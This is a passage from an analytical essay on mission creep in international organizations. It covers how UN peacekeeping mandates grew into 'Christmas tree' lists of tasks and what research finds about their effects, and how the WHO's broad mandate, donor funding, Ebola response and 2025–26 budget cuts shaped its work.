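*World Bank Follies*, published in the magazine *Reason*, treats economic growth as the Bank's original objective and the global poverty goals of the 2000s as a departure from it.

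The critics agree more about which countries the Bank should lend to than about which subjects it should work on. Einhorn, the Meltzer Commission and Bessent all want better-off countries to stop borrowing from it, and the Global Policy Forum Europe likewise wants it to concentrate on people whom other banks neglect. The critics disagree about climate, private finance and energy, which some consider part of the Bank's core mission and others consider mission creep.

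The Bank's founding treaty of 1944 would not settle which tasks belong to its core mandate. It lists rebuilding economies after the war, which the Bank finished long ago in Europe and has now taken up again in Ukraine. It also lists developing poorer countries and improving living standards and conditions for workers, which can justify a clinic as easily as a dam. Another listed purpose is promoting private foreign investment through guarantees, so Banga's most controversial priority has one of the oldest claims to be part of the core.

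## UN peacekeeping: what happens when missions are given many unlike tasks

UN peacekeeping allows better comparisons than the World Bank, whose record is hard to interpret partly because the whole institution has only one mandate at a time. The Security Council writes a separate mandate for each peacekeeping mission and revises it from time to time. Missions under the same headquarters can therefore have very different tasks, and a single mission's list of tasks can grow and shrink over its lifetime.

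### From watching ceasefires to rebuilding states

During the Cold War, peacekeepers mostly monitored ceasefires and stood between armies that had agreed to stop fighting. The force that the UN sent to Cyprus in 1964 had two main tasks, preventing new hostilities and helping to restore law and order, and its mandate took up one paragraph. The mandate for the mission in the Central African Republic runs to fourteen pages. Peacekeepers there have to protect civilians, coordinate help with elections, extend the government's authority, monitor human rights, assist with reform of the security forces, and support national and local reconciliation. *Decorating the "Christmas Tree"* (Oksamytna and Lundgren, 2021) contrasts the two missions to explain the UN term "Christmas tree" mandate, which means one to which everybody in the negotiations has added something. In 2018 the Secretary-General, António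 Guterres, implored the Security Council to end such mandates.

The number of tasks has risen steeply. *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset* (Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues, 2022) covers 41 kinds of task in Security Council resolutions on 27 missions in Africa. The five oldest missions, from the early 1990s, started with an average of 5.8 tasks, and the five that began in the 2010s started with an average of 20.8. Some of this growth comes from more detailed wording. Earlier resolutions referred to "security sector reform", while later ones list police and military reform separately, and some add courts and prisons.

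UN peacekeeping missions have moved into new fields. Most of those launched since 2000 have had to strengthen state institutions, reconcile communities or promote economic development, which none of the earliest missions had to do. At the end of the 1990s, only the mission in Sierra Leone had orders to protect civilians, but nearly all missions have had such orders since.

By 2016, the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had little in common with the one that states had agreed to in 1999. It began as a small liaison mission that helped to observe a ceasefire. The Security Council added disarmament and reconciliation in 2000, then elections, state capacity and an arms embargo in 2003, and offensive operations in 2004. After the country voted in 2006, the Council ended some tasks, such as help with legal reform, but added public information and work with civil society. It started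 to reduce the list only in 2016.

### Who hung the ornaments

Before the Council sets up a mission, it normally asks for a report from the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. Officials visit the country and recommend a list of tasks. One Council member, known as the penholder and usually the United States, Britain or France, then drafts the resolution. These three tend to negotiate among themselves before bringing in China and Russia, and finally the elected members.

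Either the Secretariat or governments could plausibly be responsible for the long lists of tasks. More tasks can justify bigger budgets and more posts for the Secretariat, and in 2015 an independent panel on peace operations complained that the Secretary-General's reports led to large mandates full of formulaic tasks. But Secretariat officials take the blame when a mission fails, which gives them a reason to keep its aims modest. Governments may want to keep costs low, or may want the mission to advance a cause of their own.

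Oksamytna and Lundgren compared the Secretariat's recommendations with the Security Council's resolutions for 19 missions that began between 1998 and 2014. The Secretariat recommended 238 tasks in all. The Council adopted 212 of them, or 89 per cent, dropped 26 and added 24 of its own. The final mandates contained 236 tasks, two fewer than the Secretariat had proposed.

The Council rejected 12 per cent of the recommended peacebuilding tasks, which are meant to change institutions and society so that peace lasts, but only 6 per cent of conventional peacekeeping tasks. It turned down support for early recovery in four cases out of nine, and justice reform in three out of ten. The tasks it added included protecting civilians, protecting women, and ensuring the safety and return of refugees, each added twice. The Secretariat was more cautious about these tasks, which may require soldiers to use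 force.

The Council also preferred to introduce unprecedented tasks itself. It accepted 20 of the 26 recommended tasks that no earlier mandate had contained, a lower rate than for recommendations in general, and seven of the 24 tasks it added were also unprecedented. The United States, which paid about 28 per cent of peacekeeping costs, was more likely than France to drop tasks and less likely to add them.

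The similar totals do not prove that the two sides agreed, because officials often adjust their proposals to what they think governments will accept. Oksamytna and Lundgren can observe only the preferences that the Secretariat was willing to publish. They also had to leave out later revisions, so their comparison omits most of the mandate growth in the Congo. Still, the Secretariat went on recommending some tasks that the Council had already rejected, so it was not simply guessing what the Council wanted. Both sides wanted long mandates, though they disagreed about some of the tasks, and the evidence does not fit the view that either side imposed long mandates on the other.

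### Measuring how unlike the tasks are

A long mandate may still be fairly coherent. To separate variety from length, Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt, in *When Do UN Peacekeeping Operations Implement Their Mandates?* (2022), sorted tasks into three fields. Security tasks include disarmament, protecting civilians and enforcing ceasefires. Peacebuilding tasks include elections, courts, police reform and humanitarian relief. The third field consists of four "cross-cutting" concerns that missions should bring into all their work: human rights, the protection of children, the prevention of sexual violence, and gender equality. Their index of mandate fragmentation is

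F = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

where each s is the share of the mandate's tasks that falls in one field. F is the probability that two tasks drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, come from different fields. It is zero when all tasks are in one field and reaches its maximum of two-thirds when they are spread evenly over all three.

In 2015 the mission in South Sudan had ten tasks, half in security and half in peacebuilding, so its fragmentation score was 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50. The mission in Liberia had 17 tasks, 13 of them in peacebuilding. Its score was 0.36 if the other four tasks were all in one field, or 0.39 if they were split equally between two. Liberia's mandate was therefore longer but less fragmented than South Sudan's. The table also includes three invented mandates.

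| Mandate | Number of tasks | Division among fields | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 2015 | 17 | 13 peacebuilding, 4 other | 0.36–0.39 |
| South Sudan, 2015 | 10 | 5 security, 5 peacebuilding | 0.50 |
| South Sudan with five more peacebuilding tasks | 15 | 5 security, 10 peacebuilding | 0.44 |
| A very short mandate | 2 | 1 security, 1 peacebuilding | 0.50 |
| A long mandate spread over everything | 30 | 10 in each field | 0.67 |

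Adding tasks can lower a mandate's score on the index, as it does in the third row, and a mandate with two tasks can score as high as one with ten. The index also gives every task the same weight, so educating voters counts as much as protecting a million people from massacre. It does not measure the kind of conflict that Carrigan studied, since two tasks can conflict within the same field or be compatible across different fields.

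Blair and colleagues expect tasks to conflict more often in fragmented mandates. Their examples include Cambodia in the early 1990s, where the UN had to disarm the warring factions and organize an election. Some factions were unwilling to give up their weapons because they might lose power in the election, and the head of the mission suspended disarmament about six months before the vote. In South Sudan, the Security Council told peacekeepers to extend the state's authority and also to protect civilians from abuses by that state, and the mission gave up on state-building.

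Similar trouble can arise between offices in the same mission. Civil affairs officers try to work closely with local authorities to settle communal disputes, while their human rights colleagues investigate complaints against those authorities. A mixed mandate adds more such offices and gives the governments supervising the mission more to disagree about and keep track of.

### Do fragmented missions carry out less of their mandate?

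Blair and colleagues studied 12 missions in Africa between 1998 and 2016. All 12 combined military and civilian work and operated under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to authorize force. For each month, the researchers used resolutions to identify which of 35 tasks a mission had to carry out or assist with, and the Secretary-General's progress reports to identify which of those tasks it had worked on. They scored peacebuilding and security separately. A mission that worked on nine of its 12 peacebuilding tasks in a month, for example, would score 0.75 for peacebuilding.

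They compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as its colonial history, and they allowed for events that affected every mission in the same year or month. They also controlled for the number of troops and police, the mission's age and experience, the length of the war, and the country's population, income and type of government. Finally, they controlled for the number of security and peacebuilding tasks, so their estimates concern how a mandate spreads a given number of tasks across fields.

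Missions with more fragmented mandates carried out a clearly smaller share of their peacebuilding tasks. The link was also negative for security tasks, but too weak to distinguish from chance. Blair and colleagues suggest that this is because civilian peacebuilders often depend on soldiers for transport and protection, whereas soldiers can do most security work without civilians. If so, combining unlike tasks mainly hinders the staff who depend on others to do their work.

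Missions did more security work when rebels were responsible for the violence, and less security work and peacebuilding when the government was. Peacekeepers are reluctant to confront the host government's army because they need the government's consent to stay in the country, and they would still need it under a shorter mandate.

Harder work could again be the real explanation, if the Council writes unusually mixed mandates for collapsed states. This is somewhat less likely because the Council often copies tasks from one mandate into another and reacts slowly to events, so mandates match local conditions only loosely. After fighting broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, the Council took six months to refocus the mission on security.

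Blair and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, which should affect a mission's work only through how fragmented its mandate is. Their instrument was the average fragmentation of all the other African missions at the time. They reasoned that a Council already running several complicated missions would hesitate to create another, and found that a mission's mandate was less fragmented when the others were more fragmented. With this method, the negative result for peacebuilding remained. The estimate for security became slightly positive but was again indistinguishable from zero.

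This instrument partly reflects the mission's own mandate, so it can carry the same bias. Suppose three missions have fragmentation scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the same year. The averages of the other two missions are then 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, respectively. The most fragmented mission gets the lowest average because its own score is left out, whether or not the Council was holding back.

Another possible flaw is that missions compete for the same limited supply of election experts, legal advisers and other civilian specialists, even though UN rules stop them from borrowing from each other's budgets. When other missions have complicated mandates, a shortage of specialists could directly reduce a mission's peacebuilding. This would probably make fragmentation look less harmful than it is, because the shortage would be worst when the mission's own mandate tended to be least fragmented.

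The measure of implementation is also generous. If a progress report mentions an activity anywhere in the country, the mission gets credit for it for every month the report covers. One workshop for judges counts as much as a national program of court reform. The UN also writes these reports about itself. Blair and colleagues argue that missions with fragmented mandates can more easily exaggerate, in which case the true effect of fragmentation would be larger than the study's estimate.

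They describe their findings as correlations but argue that the different methods together support a causal reading. That seems fair for peacebuilding, though 12 missions on one continent are a small sample. There is no good evidence that fragmentation harms security work. Hellmuller et al. (2023), in *What Is in a Mandate?*, have since built a dataset that also includes the UN's political missions, so researchers could now study mandates well beyond Africa.

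### Broad missions and lasting peace

All of this concerns process performance. Studies of outcomes are much kinder to broad mandates.

*International Peacebuilding* (Doyle and Sambanis 2000) examined civil wars since the Second World War and found that UN peace operations made a positive difference. The evidence was especially strong for multidimensional missions, which include extensive civilian work such as economic reconstruction, institutional reform and overseeing elections. Fortna (2004) reviewed this result and noted that the few early studies of the question contradicted each other. Later research has mostly supported Doyle and Sambanis's finding. According to Di Salvatore and colleagues, multidimensional missions have done more to prevent a return to war than missions that only monitor or separate the parties.

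Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, tried to estimate peacekeeping's total effect on conflict. A mission can make a war less deadly, shorten it, stop it from restarting and keep it from spreading to neighbors, and studies that look at only one of these effects miss the rest. They fitted a statistical model to conflicts since 1960 and simulated the years from 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. They estimate that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two-thirds less major armed conflict than without peacekeeping, and 150,000 fewer people would have died.

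In *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This*, a summary for general readers, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2018) put the cost of this policy at $17 billion a year, roughly double what the UN was spending. They also report that the reduction in conflict came mainly from the more ambitious missions, not from those that aimed to preserve the status quo.

However, the "ambitious" missions here include both missions with a wide range of civilian tasks and enforcement missions, which were distinguished by their permission to use force. An enforcement mission could have a fairly narrow mandate and still count as strong. The simulation's political assumptions are also optimistic. Its most ambitious scenario has peacekeepers in most of the world's armed conflicts, but the Security Council never agreed to send a mission to fight or contain the war in Syria.

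Civilian work seems to have an effect of its own. In *Does Peacekeeping Really Bring Peace?*, Kirschner and Miller (2019) studied sexual violence by combatants in civil wars and found that larger missions and multidimensional ones were better at reducing it. Governments responded faster than rebels to the arrival of troops, but rebels were especially responsive to missions with many civilian staff.

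The most direct evidence on adding a field of work to a mission's mandate comes from *UN Peacekeeping and Democratization in Conflict-Affected Countries* (2023) by Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt, who had earlier found that fragmented missions leave more peacebuilding undone. The paper examines whether peacekeepers make countries more democratic, using an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1 and covering African countries during and after civil wars between 1991 and 2016. The predicted score was 0.338 without a UN mandate to promote democracy and 0.459 with one. The difference of 0.121 is slightly more than the gain expected when a country moves from civil war to at least a year of peace.

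The improvement was smallest during war. Each additional 1,000 civilian staff was associated with a gain of 0.035, compared with 0.008 for the same number of troops and police. Of the democracy tasks, election work accounted for most of the relationship. An instrumental variable based on the mandates of other missions supported the main result for the full sample, but was too weak to confirm it separately for countries at war and countries at peace.

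Part of the 0.121 gap may reflect the staff and money that arrived along with the democracy tasks, because the estimate does not hold the size of the mission constant. The estimate also combines cases in which the Council sent a new mission with cases in which it added democracy tasks to an existing mandate. Only the second group tests what happens when a mission's mandate gets broader.

Nobody yet knows how long such gains last. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri reviewed research on whether peacekeeping works and found that no one had compared its short-term and long-term effects on a country's political, social and economic development.

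### How a mission can do less of its mandate and more good

The two sets of findings can be reconciled, because a broad mission can work on a smaller share of its tasks but more tasks in total. Suppose a narrow mission has six security tasks and works on five of them, or 83 per cent. A broad mission has the same six security tasks and ten peacebuilding tasks. It works on five of each, which is twice as many tasks as the narrow mission but only 63 per cent of its own total. These figures are invented, but they match the finding that fragmentation reduces missions' peacebuilding work without noticeably reducing their security work.

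The example assumes that the extra tasks come with extra money. In peacekeeping they usually do, at least on paper, because the UN draws up a separate budget for each mission based on its mandate. A mission therefore differs from an organization with a fixed budget that runs out of working money as its tasks multiply. This difference may be the main reason broad mandates look better in peacekeeping than critics of mission creep would predict.

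The studies also use different comparisons. The implementation study tested whether more fragmented missions did worse than less fragmented ones, but all 12 of its missions were broad by Cold War standards. Outcome studies mostly compare broad missions with simple monitoring missions or with no mission. Expanding a mandate from 2 tasks to 10 could therefore help a country a good deal, while expanding it from 10 to 20 could do little good or even some harm. None of these studies tests the second expansion, which is the one that concerns critics of "Christmas tree" mandates.

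A task can also be useful when a mission is unable to complete it. Laurent Gbagbo, then president of Côte d'Ivoire, put off elections from 2005 to 2009. The UN mission could not organize a vote that the government refused to hold, so it was failing by the measure of implementation. Blair and colleagues argue in their democracy study that the mandate still showed the opposition and civil society that the UN had not given up on an election, so they could keep preparing for one. In their sample, missions with a democracy mandate worked on it 85.5 per cent of the time, which made such mandates usually credible.

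Missions can also do damage by neglecting what they promised to do. During mass killings near the Congolese town of Beni, peacekeepers reportedly hid in their camps, and angry crowds demanded that they carry out their mandate or leave. Civilians also died at a UN base in South Sudan, but others saw peacekeepers trying to repel the attackers and praised them for it. Putting a task such as protecting people from massacre in a mandate without the means or the will to attempt it may be worse than leaving it out, though this risk is much lower for voter education.

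The Council rarely indicates which tasks in a Christmas tree mandate matter most or should come first, and this is a better objection to such mandates than their length. The 2015 panel complained about this lack of order, and Blair and colleagues found no sign that missions set an order themselves by concentrating on security early and peacebuilding later.

### Shorter mandates and smaller budgets

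Cutting tasks also has risks, as Alex Bellamy and Charles Hunt warned in a 2019 essay for the IPI Global Observatory, though they accepted that it had benefits. One risk is that a mission could lose flexibility, since a broad mandate lets it respond to opportunities that nobody at UN headquarters anticipated. If the Security Council removes election support and the parties then unexpectedly agree to hold elections, the mission has to wait for a new resolution before it can help.

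If the Security Council deletes a task to narrow a mission's mandate, it could be unable to restore it later. By the late 2010s Russia and China were contesting more of the liberal language in peacekeeping resolutions, and they later forced the phrase "progress towards democratic governance" out of a draft on a UN mission in Sudan. This is a reason to rank tasks and leave the lower ones inactive rather than delete them, although the mission could still be accused of ignoring its orders.

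In October 2025 UN officials announced that they would send home about a quarter of the troops and police in nine missions, some 13,000 to 14,000 people, along with many civilian staff. The missions were short of money because member states had not paid their dues in full, and the United States owed by far the most. The announcement set cuts in staff and spending but left the mandates unchanged, since only the Security Council can remove tasks from them. The immediate effect was that some tasks lost their funding.

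Missions under strain have dropped different tasks first. The mission in Cambodia gave up disarmament to save the election, while the one in South Sudan gave up state-building so that it could protect civilians. Evidence from Africa suggests that peacebuilding is usually more likely to be cut. Sending soldiers home could reduce it even if no civilian staff lose their jobs, because election officers and legal advisers cannot travel through dangerous areas without an escort. If missions drop this work, they will be narrower in practice, but Doyle and Sambanis's findings give little reason to expect them to be more effective as a result.

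While these cuts were under way, the UN was reviewing what its missions are for. Member states had requested the review in September 2024 as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Guterres presented the report to the General Assembly on August 26, 2026 (United Nations Peace Operations, *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*). He called for "a reset in how we think about and use peace operations" (Xinhua, *Guterres urges UN peace operations to adapt to new global realities*, 2026). He wanted more preventive diplomacy and peacemaking, and more agile, cheaper missions. He said success depends on appropriate mandates, the will of the parties and the support of governments.

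The review's own list is long, with 15 priorities and 47 recommendations. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organization, doubts in its analysis *Africa* (2026) that much will come of them. A new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027 and may have other priorities. A similar loss of interest helps explain why the UN carried out so little of what the 2015 panel proposed.

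The next Secretary-General could still start with the Secretariat's own reports, which don't require a vote. The Security Council has usually adopted most of what officials recommend, so a shorter list of recommendations, ranked by importance, would probably lead to shorter mandates, unless the Council added tasks of its own.

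## The World Health Organization: a universal health mandate on a small budget

A UN peacekeeping mission usually gets a budget based on its mandate. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) set its tasks together, but most of its money comes from donors acting separately, and the funding seldom matches the tasks.

The WHO's mandate is almost unlimited. Its constitution, in force since 1948, sets its objective as "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health", and counts mental and social well-being as part of health. Its base budget for 2026–2027 is $4.2 billion, or about 26 cents a year per person worldwide. Emergency work and polio eradication have separate budgets of about $2 billion for the same two years.

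### Four kinds of work

People who complain that the WHO does too much may mean that it works on too many health problems, or that it does too many kinds of work on each one. Its work on any problem can take four forms.

Setting standards is probably the best value for money, because one good guideline can serve every country. WHO experts write vaccine guidelines, provide reference materials for laboratories and check the quality of medicines. Outbreak alert and response depends on the International Health Regulations, binding rules that member states overhauled in 2005 and amended in 2024. They require governments to report dangerous outbreaks and allow the WHO's Director-General to declare an international emergency. Technical help means advising health ministries, for example on how to control malaria or pay for hospitals. In field operations, WHO staff deliver supplies or organize health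 care themselves, mostly in wars and disasters.

The four functions need different staff and ways of working. A guideline can take two years of expert review, whereas an outbreak may call for a decision within days. The functions can also conflict. An alert may drive away a country's tourists and close its export markets, yet the WHO needs that country's government to let its teams in. Carrigan found that conflicts of this kind, in which an agency has to support and restrain the same target, were especially damaging in the United States. An organization that dealt only with Ebola would face an equally severe conflict.

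### How the work grew and who steered it

In its early decades the WHO was best known for campaigns against single diseases. Its malaria campaign fell short, but its smallpox campaign succeeded, and in 1980 member states declared the disease eradicated. In 1978 they had also adopted the much wider goal of primary health care for everyone. The WHO later took on AIDS, tobacco, obesity, air pollution and climate change.

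Many of these additions came from the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, where each country has one vote. The Assembly passed 28 resolutions in 2025, up from 17 the year before, according to The Wire's *The WHO's Existential Problem May Have a Cure, But Approach Matters*. Baker, Bonnifield and Madan Keller (2025), in *A Lean World Health Organization for the Global Good*, point out that the Assembly makes requests with too little regard for whether the staff can carry them out, and that these requests never expire.

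Donors steered the WHO's work toward their own priorities. Voluntary contributions grew from 20 per cent of its budget in 1970 to close to 80 per cent by 2010, as member states froze their assessed contributions and later let them shrink. *Local orders in international organisations* (Hanrieder, 2013) describes how programs that were good at raising money could agree terms directly with donors and escape central control, while projects that the Assembly had approved still had to seek funding. In 2011 the Director-General, Margaret Chan, called the organization overstretched.

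The WHO still depends on donors. Its revenue in 2025 was $3.1 billion, of which 83 per cent came from voluntary contributions and 13 per cent from assessed contributions, the dues that member states pay, according to Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations. Only 8 per cent of the voluntary money for the program budget was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme. In 2022 member states agreed to raise their dues in steps to cover half of the base budget by 2030–31, but in 2024–25 the dues covered 17 per cent.

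On these figures, the WHO could move at most about $600 million between subjects in 2025, or a fifth of its revenue. Noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes now account for most of the world's ill health, but work on them has been short of money for years because few donors choose to fund it. Shortening the list of resolutions would free less money than critics of the broad mandate might expect, because if the Assembly dropped a subject that a donor pays for, the donor could take the money elsewhere.

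### The rise and contraction of the AIDS program

Theories of international organizations, whether they stress self-interest or bureaucratic culture, generally predict that officials will expand their work when they can. Hanrieder studied a case in which the WHO did the opposite.

In 1987 the WHO set up what became the Global Programme on AIDS. Yearly contributions grew from $30 million to $90 million by 1990, when the program had 400 staff and was the largest in the organization. Its head, Jonathan Mann, treated AIDS as a social problem as well as a medical one, and worked on sex education, condoms, blood safety and human rights. Donors let Mann's team decide how to spend their contributions. According to *Disease in a Debt Crisis*, the WHO also made itself the only channel for AIDS money between donors and governments, and governments had to accept its strategy to receive the money.

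The WHO's structure made it hard to move this fast. It has six regional offices, and the governments of each region elect the regional director, who controls most of the region's budget and appointments. Many African governments feared the stigma of AIDS or denied that they had a problem with it. Mann got around the regional offices by hiring staff centrally and reporting straight to the Director-General, Halfdan Mahler, who protected the program. The regional directors and the heads of less fashionable programs resented this.

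Hiroshi Nakajima succeeded Mahler in 1988. He had needed three ballots to win, with votes mainly from developing countries, and he relied on the regional directors to deliver those votes again. He also preferred technical medicine to social campaigns, and Mann's fame made them rivals. Nakajima put the program back under normal procedures, restricted its work with outside groups and delayed Mann's travel requests. Mann resigned in 1990. The program concentrated on treatment and medical research under its new head.

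Donors had not asked for any of this, and their contributions began to fall in 1991. Nakajima won re-election in 1993 over strong Western opposition. When the UN created a joint AIDS program, UNAIDS, in the mid-1990s, the WHO asked to lead it but got one non-voting seat. By the late 1990s the WHO had three full-time professionals working on HIV, and it needed nearly a decade to rebuild.

Hanrieder concludes that coalitions between particular member states and groups of staff can matter more than any interest of the organization as a whole. A coalition's power depends on whether its states have money and whether its staff can block decisions.

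| States in the coalition | Allied staff can block decisions | Allied staff cannot block decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | They can reform the whole organization | Individual programs expand on their own |
| Recipients of aid | They can make a program shrink | Little or no effect |

Mann had the donors' support, but Nakajima had the power to block him. At the World Bank these two kinds of power mostly coincide, because the countries that pay the most have the most votes. At the WHO they do not, so donors who cannot win a vote fund the programs they like. Hanrieder thinks the WHO's work now usually grows this way. This is mission creep that neither the leadership nor the membership as a whole has chosen.

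The contraction also resembles what critics of mission creep often recommend. The program dropped its social and political work, kept to its medical core, and lost money and influence as a result. This is weak evidence against narrowing in general, because Nakajima seems to have acted as much to regain control as to improve focus. Hanrieder also did not measure whether fewer people received help, and other agencies took over much of the work. Hanrieder warns that the quarrel inside the WHO was only one reason for the creation of UNAIDS.

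### What failed in the Ebola response

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in December 2013 killed more than 11,000 people. It is the hardest test of whether the WHO's broad mandate has diluted its work, because no other organization had the job of warning the world about outbreaks and helping to stop them. The WHO called the outbreak unprecedented in April 2014 but declared an international emergency only on 8 August, after about 1,000 people had died. Observers cited in Devex's *What we know as WHO heads into historic election* linked the delay to a shortage of money, a rigid bureaucracy and a mandate that was almost impossible to carry out.

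Chan appointed six outside experts, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, to assess the response. Their first report, WHO's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), found that the WHO lacked both the capacity and the culture for emergency operations. It also blamed a late understanding of how this outbreak differed from earlier ones, unreliable reporting, poor flow of information inside the WHO and difficult negotiations with governments. The final version, WHO's *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), called for significant changes by both member states and staff.

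Some of this counts against a broad mandate. The panel described an organization without a habit of quick decisions, which come less naturally to people who spend most of their time building agreement on guidelines. Barnett and Finnemore would expect this where one profession's way of working dominates. But the problem comes from combining unlike functions and has little to do with the number of diseases the WHO covers. The panel listed other crises competing for the WHO's attention in 2014, including polio, two kinds of avian flu, MERS and the wars in Syria and South Sudan. All of these were emergencies, so an agency devoted to health emergencies would have faced them too.

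Budget cuts are harder to separate from the breadth of the mandate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the WHO gave less priority to emergency work. Its budget for 2014–15 allotted about half as much to outbreak and crisis response as the previous one, and more to noncommunicable diseases. An organization with only one task could not have moved money like this. But donors could still have cut such an organization's budget in a quiet year, and the panel thought that governments everywhere had neglected preparation. It argued that the epidemic might have looked very different if governments had spent comparable sums over the previous five years on basic health care, outbreak preparation and new medicines.

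Regional autonomy had little to do with how many subjects the WHO covered. Experienced staff at headquarters and in the African regional office sent warnings early in the Ebola crisis. The panel, quoted in IFLScience's *Expert Panel Slams WHO Over Ebola Response*, said these warnings either did not reach senior leaders or failed to impress them. A regional director who depends on the votes of local governments has a reason to be tactful about their outbreaks, even in an organization with a narrower mandate.

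The affected governments feared the consequences of reporting cases, and many countries justified that fear by imposing travel and trade restrictions beyond what the WHO had advised. Akst's *WHO Unfit for Public Health Emergency* reports that the panel thought the WHO too dependent on "good diplomacy". Member states had also neglected their own duties. By January 2015 only 64 had told the WHO that they met the basic requirements for detecting and handling outbreaks, 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status or plans. A 2011 review, which followed the swine flu pandemic, had recommended changes to the Regulations, but governments had not acted on them.

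Breadth also helped in one country, Nigeria. A traveler brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014, and Nigeria stopped the outbreak at 20 cases, partly by using staff and an operations center that it and its partners, including the WHO, had built up to fight polio.

The panel considered moving health emergencies to a new agency or to another part of the UN, but preferred to strengthen the WHO's own emergency capacity rather than narrow its mandate. A new agency would have needed time, money and its own administrative systems, and either body would still have had to consult the WHO on medical questions and on the Regulations. Since Chan had appointed the panel's members, they may have been inclined to keep the job at the WHO, but their practical argument is a good one, because splitting off emergencies would have turned a division within the WHO into a division between two organizations.

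### Emergency work after Ebola

In 2016 the WHO merged its outbreak and humanitarian work into one Health Emergencies Programme, as the panel had advised. The program has its own budget and a clearer line of command, and an independent committee oversees it. The WHO also set up a contingency fund, with a target of $100 million, so that teams could start work before donors responded to an appeal. These changes gave one group of staff a narrower job while the WHO kept its broad mandate, which is close to the solution in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model for cases where some tasks draw effort away from others.

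It is hard to say whether this worked. The WHO reacted much faster to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, but by then it also had an effective vaccine. A second outbreak that year, in the country's war-torn east, lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people.

COVID-19 tested the WHO on a much larger scale. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported that the WHO could have declared it on 22 January, at the emergency committee's first meeting. The panel put greater weight on the delay after the declaration, as many governments waited through February to see what would happen. It concluded that the WHO had too little power to investigate outbreaks and too little dependable money, and recommended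 raising members' dues to cover two-thirds of its base budget.

Clark and Johnson Sirleaf's panel wanted the WHO to concentrate on guidance and technical advice and to coordinate emergency operations, but usually to leave buying and delivering supplies to others. Stocking's panel had given similar advice. It also wanted the WHO to run emergencies, but told it to rely on the World Food Programme for transport instead of building its own. Neither panel suggested that work on cancer or tobacco had caused the delays.

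### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States, the WHO's largest contributor, would leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Member states reduced the base budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the WHO had 9.4 per cent fewer staff by December 2025 and expected to lose nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Headquarters went from 67 departments to 36.

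This forced the WHO to choose which work to drop. It gave up scientific leadership of some clinical trials, including trials on tuberculosis and newborn health, but kept setting standards for trials. It let the UN's population and children's agencies lead some reproductive health work in humanitarian crises, and let other organizations handle the logistics of transferring medical technology to new manufacturers. These choices are sensible because in each case the WHO dropped work that other organizations can do and kept what they find hard.

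However, such choices do not explain most of the cuts. The WHO planned nearly equal cuts of 14 to 15 per cent for all its regions. Baker and colleagues see this as a way to keep member states content, since the regions' needs differ too much to justify equal cuts. By May 2026 headquarters had taken the largest budget cut, at 16 per cent, and its share of the staff was falling as the shares of the country and regional offices rose. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* treats this as evidence that the WHO was protecting the wrong things, though the writer is unsure whether the WHO's leaders or its member states were responsible.

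Emergency work, which almost everyone counts as part of the core, was badly short of money. In May 2026 the emergency operations budget had a gap of $553 million, compared with $420 million in the base budget, and the contingency fund held less than $20 million. The committee that oversees the emergencies program warned that the WHO might repeat its mistake after 2008. The day before the Assembly opened that month, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency over a new Ebola outbreak in the Congo and Uganda. Britain told the WHO's board that the emergencies program was still short of resources.

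Emergency work was vulnerable because it depends on special appeals, and donors had less to give. Calling a function the core of a mandate does not protect it unless flexible funding also goes to it first.

The cuts are therefore a poor test of whether a narrower organization works better, because money and staff fell much faster than tasks, and the 28 resolutions of 2025 added new tasks. Raul Thomas, an assistant director-general, told the Assembly that people expected the same results from a smaller workforce. Staff told Swissinfo that they had to choose between responding to an emergency and working on guidelines, and could no longer do both properly.

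### A lean WHO and its critics

Baker, Bonnifield and Madan Keller of the Center for Global Development proposed a much more deliberate contraction in July 2025. They start from what only the WHO can offer: coverage of every country, a legitimacy from its members that no foundation has, and a technical purpose. On that basis they propose three priorities: leading and convening governments, protecting the world from outbreaks, and producing global public goods, such as standards and data, that every country can use.

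Baker and colleagues would have the WHO give up almost all technical help to individual countries, apart from help with outbreaks. They argue that local organizations, universities and consultants could provide it more cheaply, and that WHO country offices spend much of their time applying for small grants and hiring temporary staff to carry them out. When aid cuts hit health budgets in 2025, the WHO advised a number of governments individually but had not yet published general guidance for all of them to use. Baker and colleagues would also give every Assembly resolution an end date and have a committee of member states draw up a yearly list of work to drop.

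The proposal was made when the WHO still lacked 35 per cent of its reduced budget. If headquarters and the global technical centers were to lose nothing, all the savings had to come from the regions. The brief set out three ways to do this.

| Part of the WHO | Approved budget, 2026–27 | Cut if all regions share equally | Cut if Africa is shielded | Cut if Africa is shielded and donors pay early |
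|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and global centers | $1,266 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Africa | $1,140 million | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The other five regions | $1,862 million | 50% | 69% | 45% |
| Total | $4,267 million | 35% | 35% | 25% |

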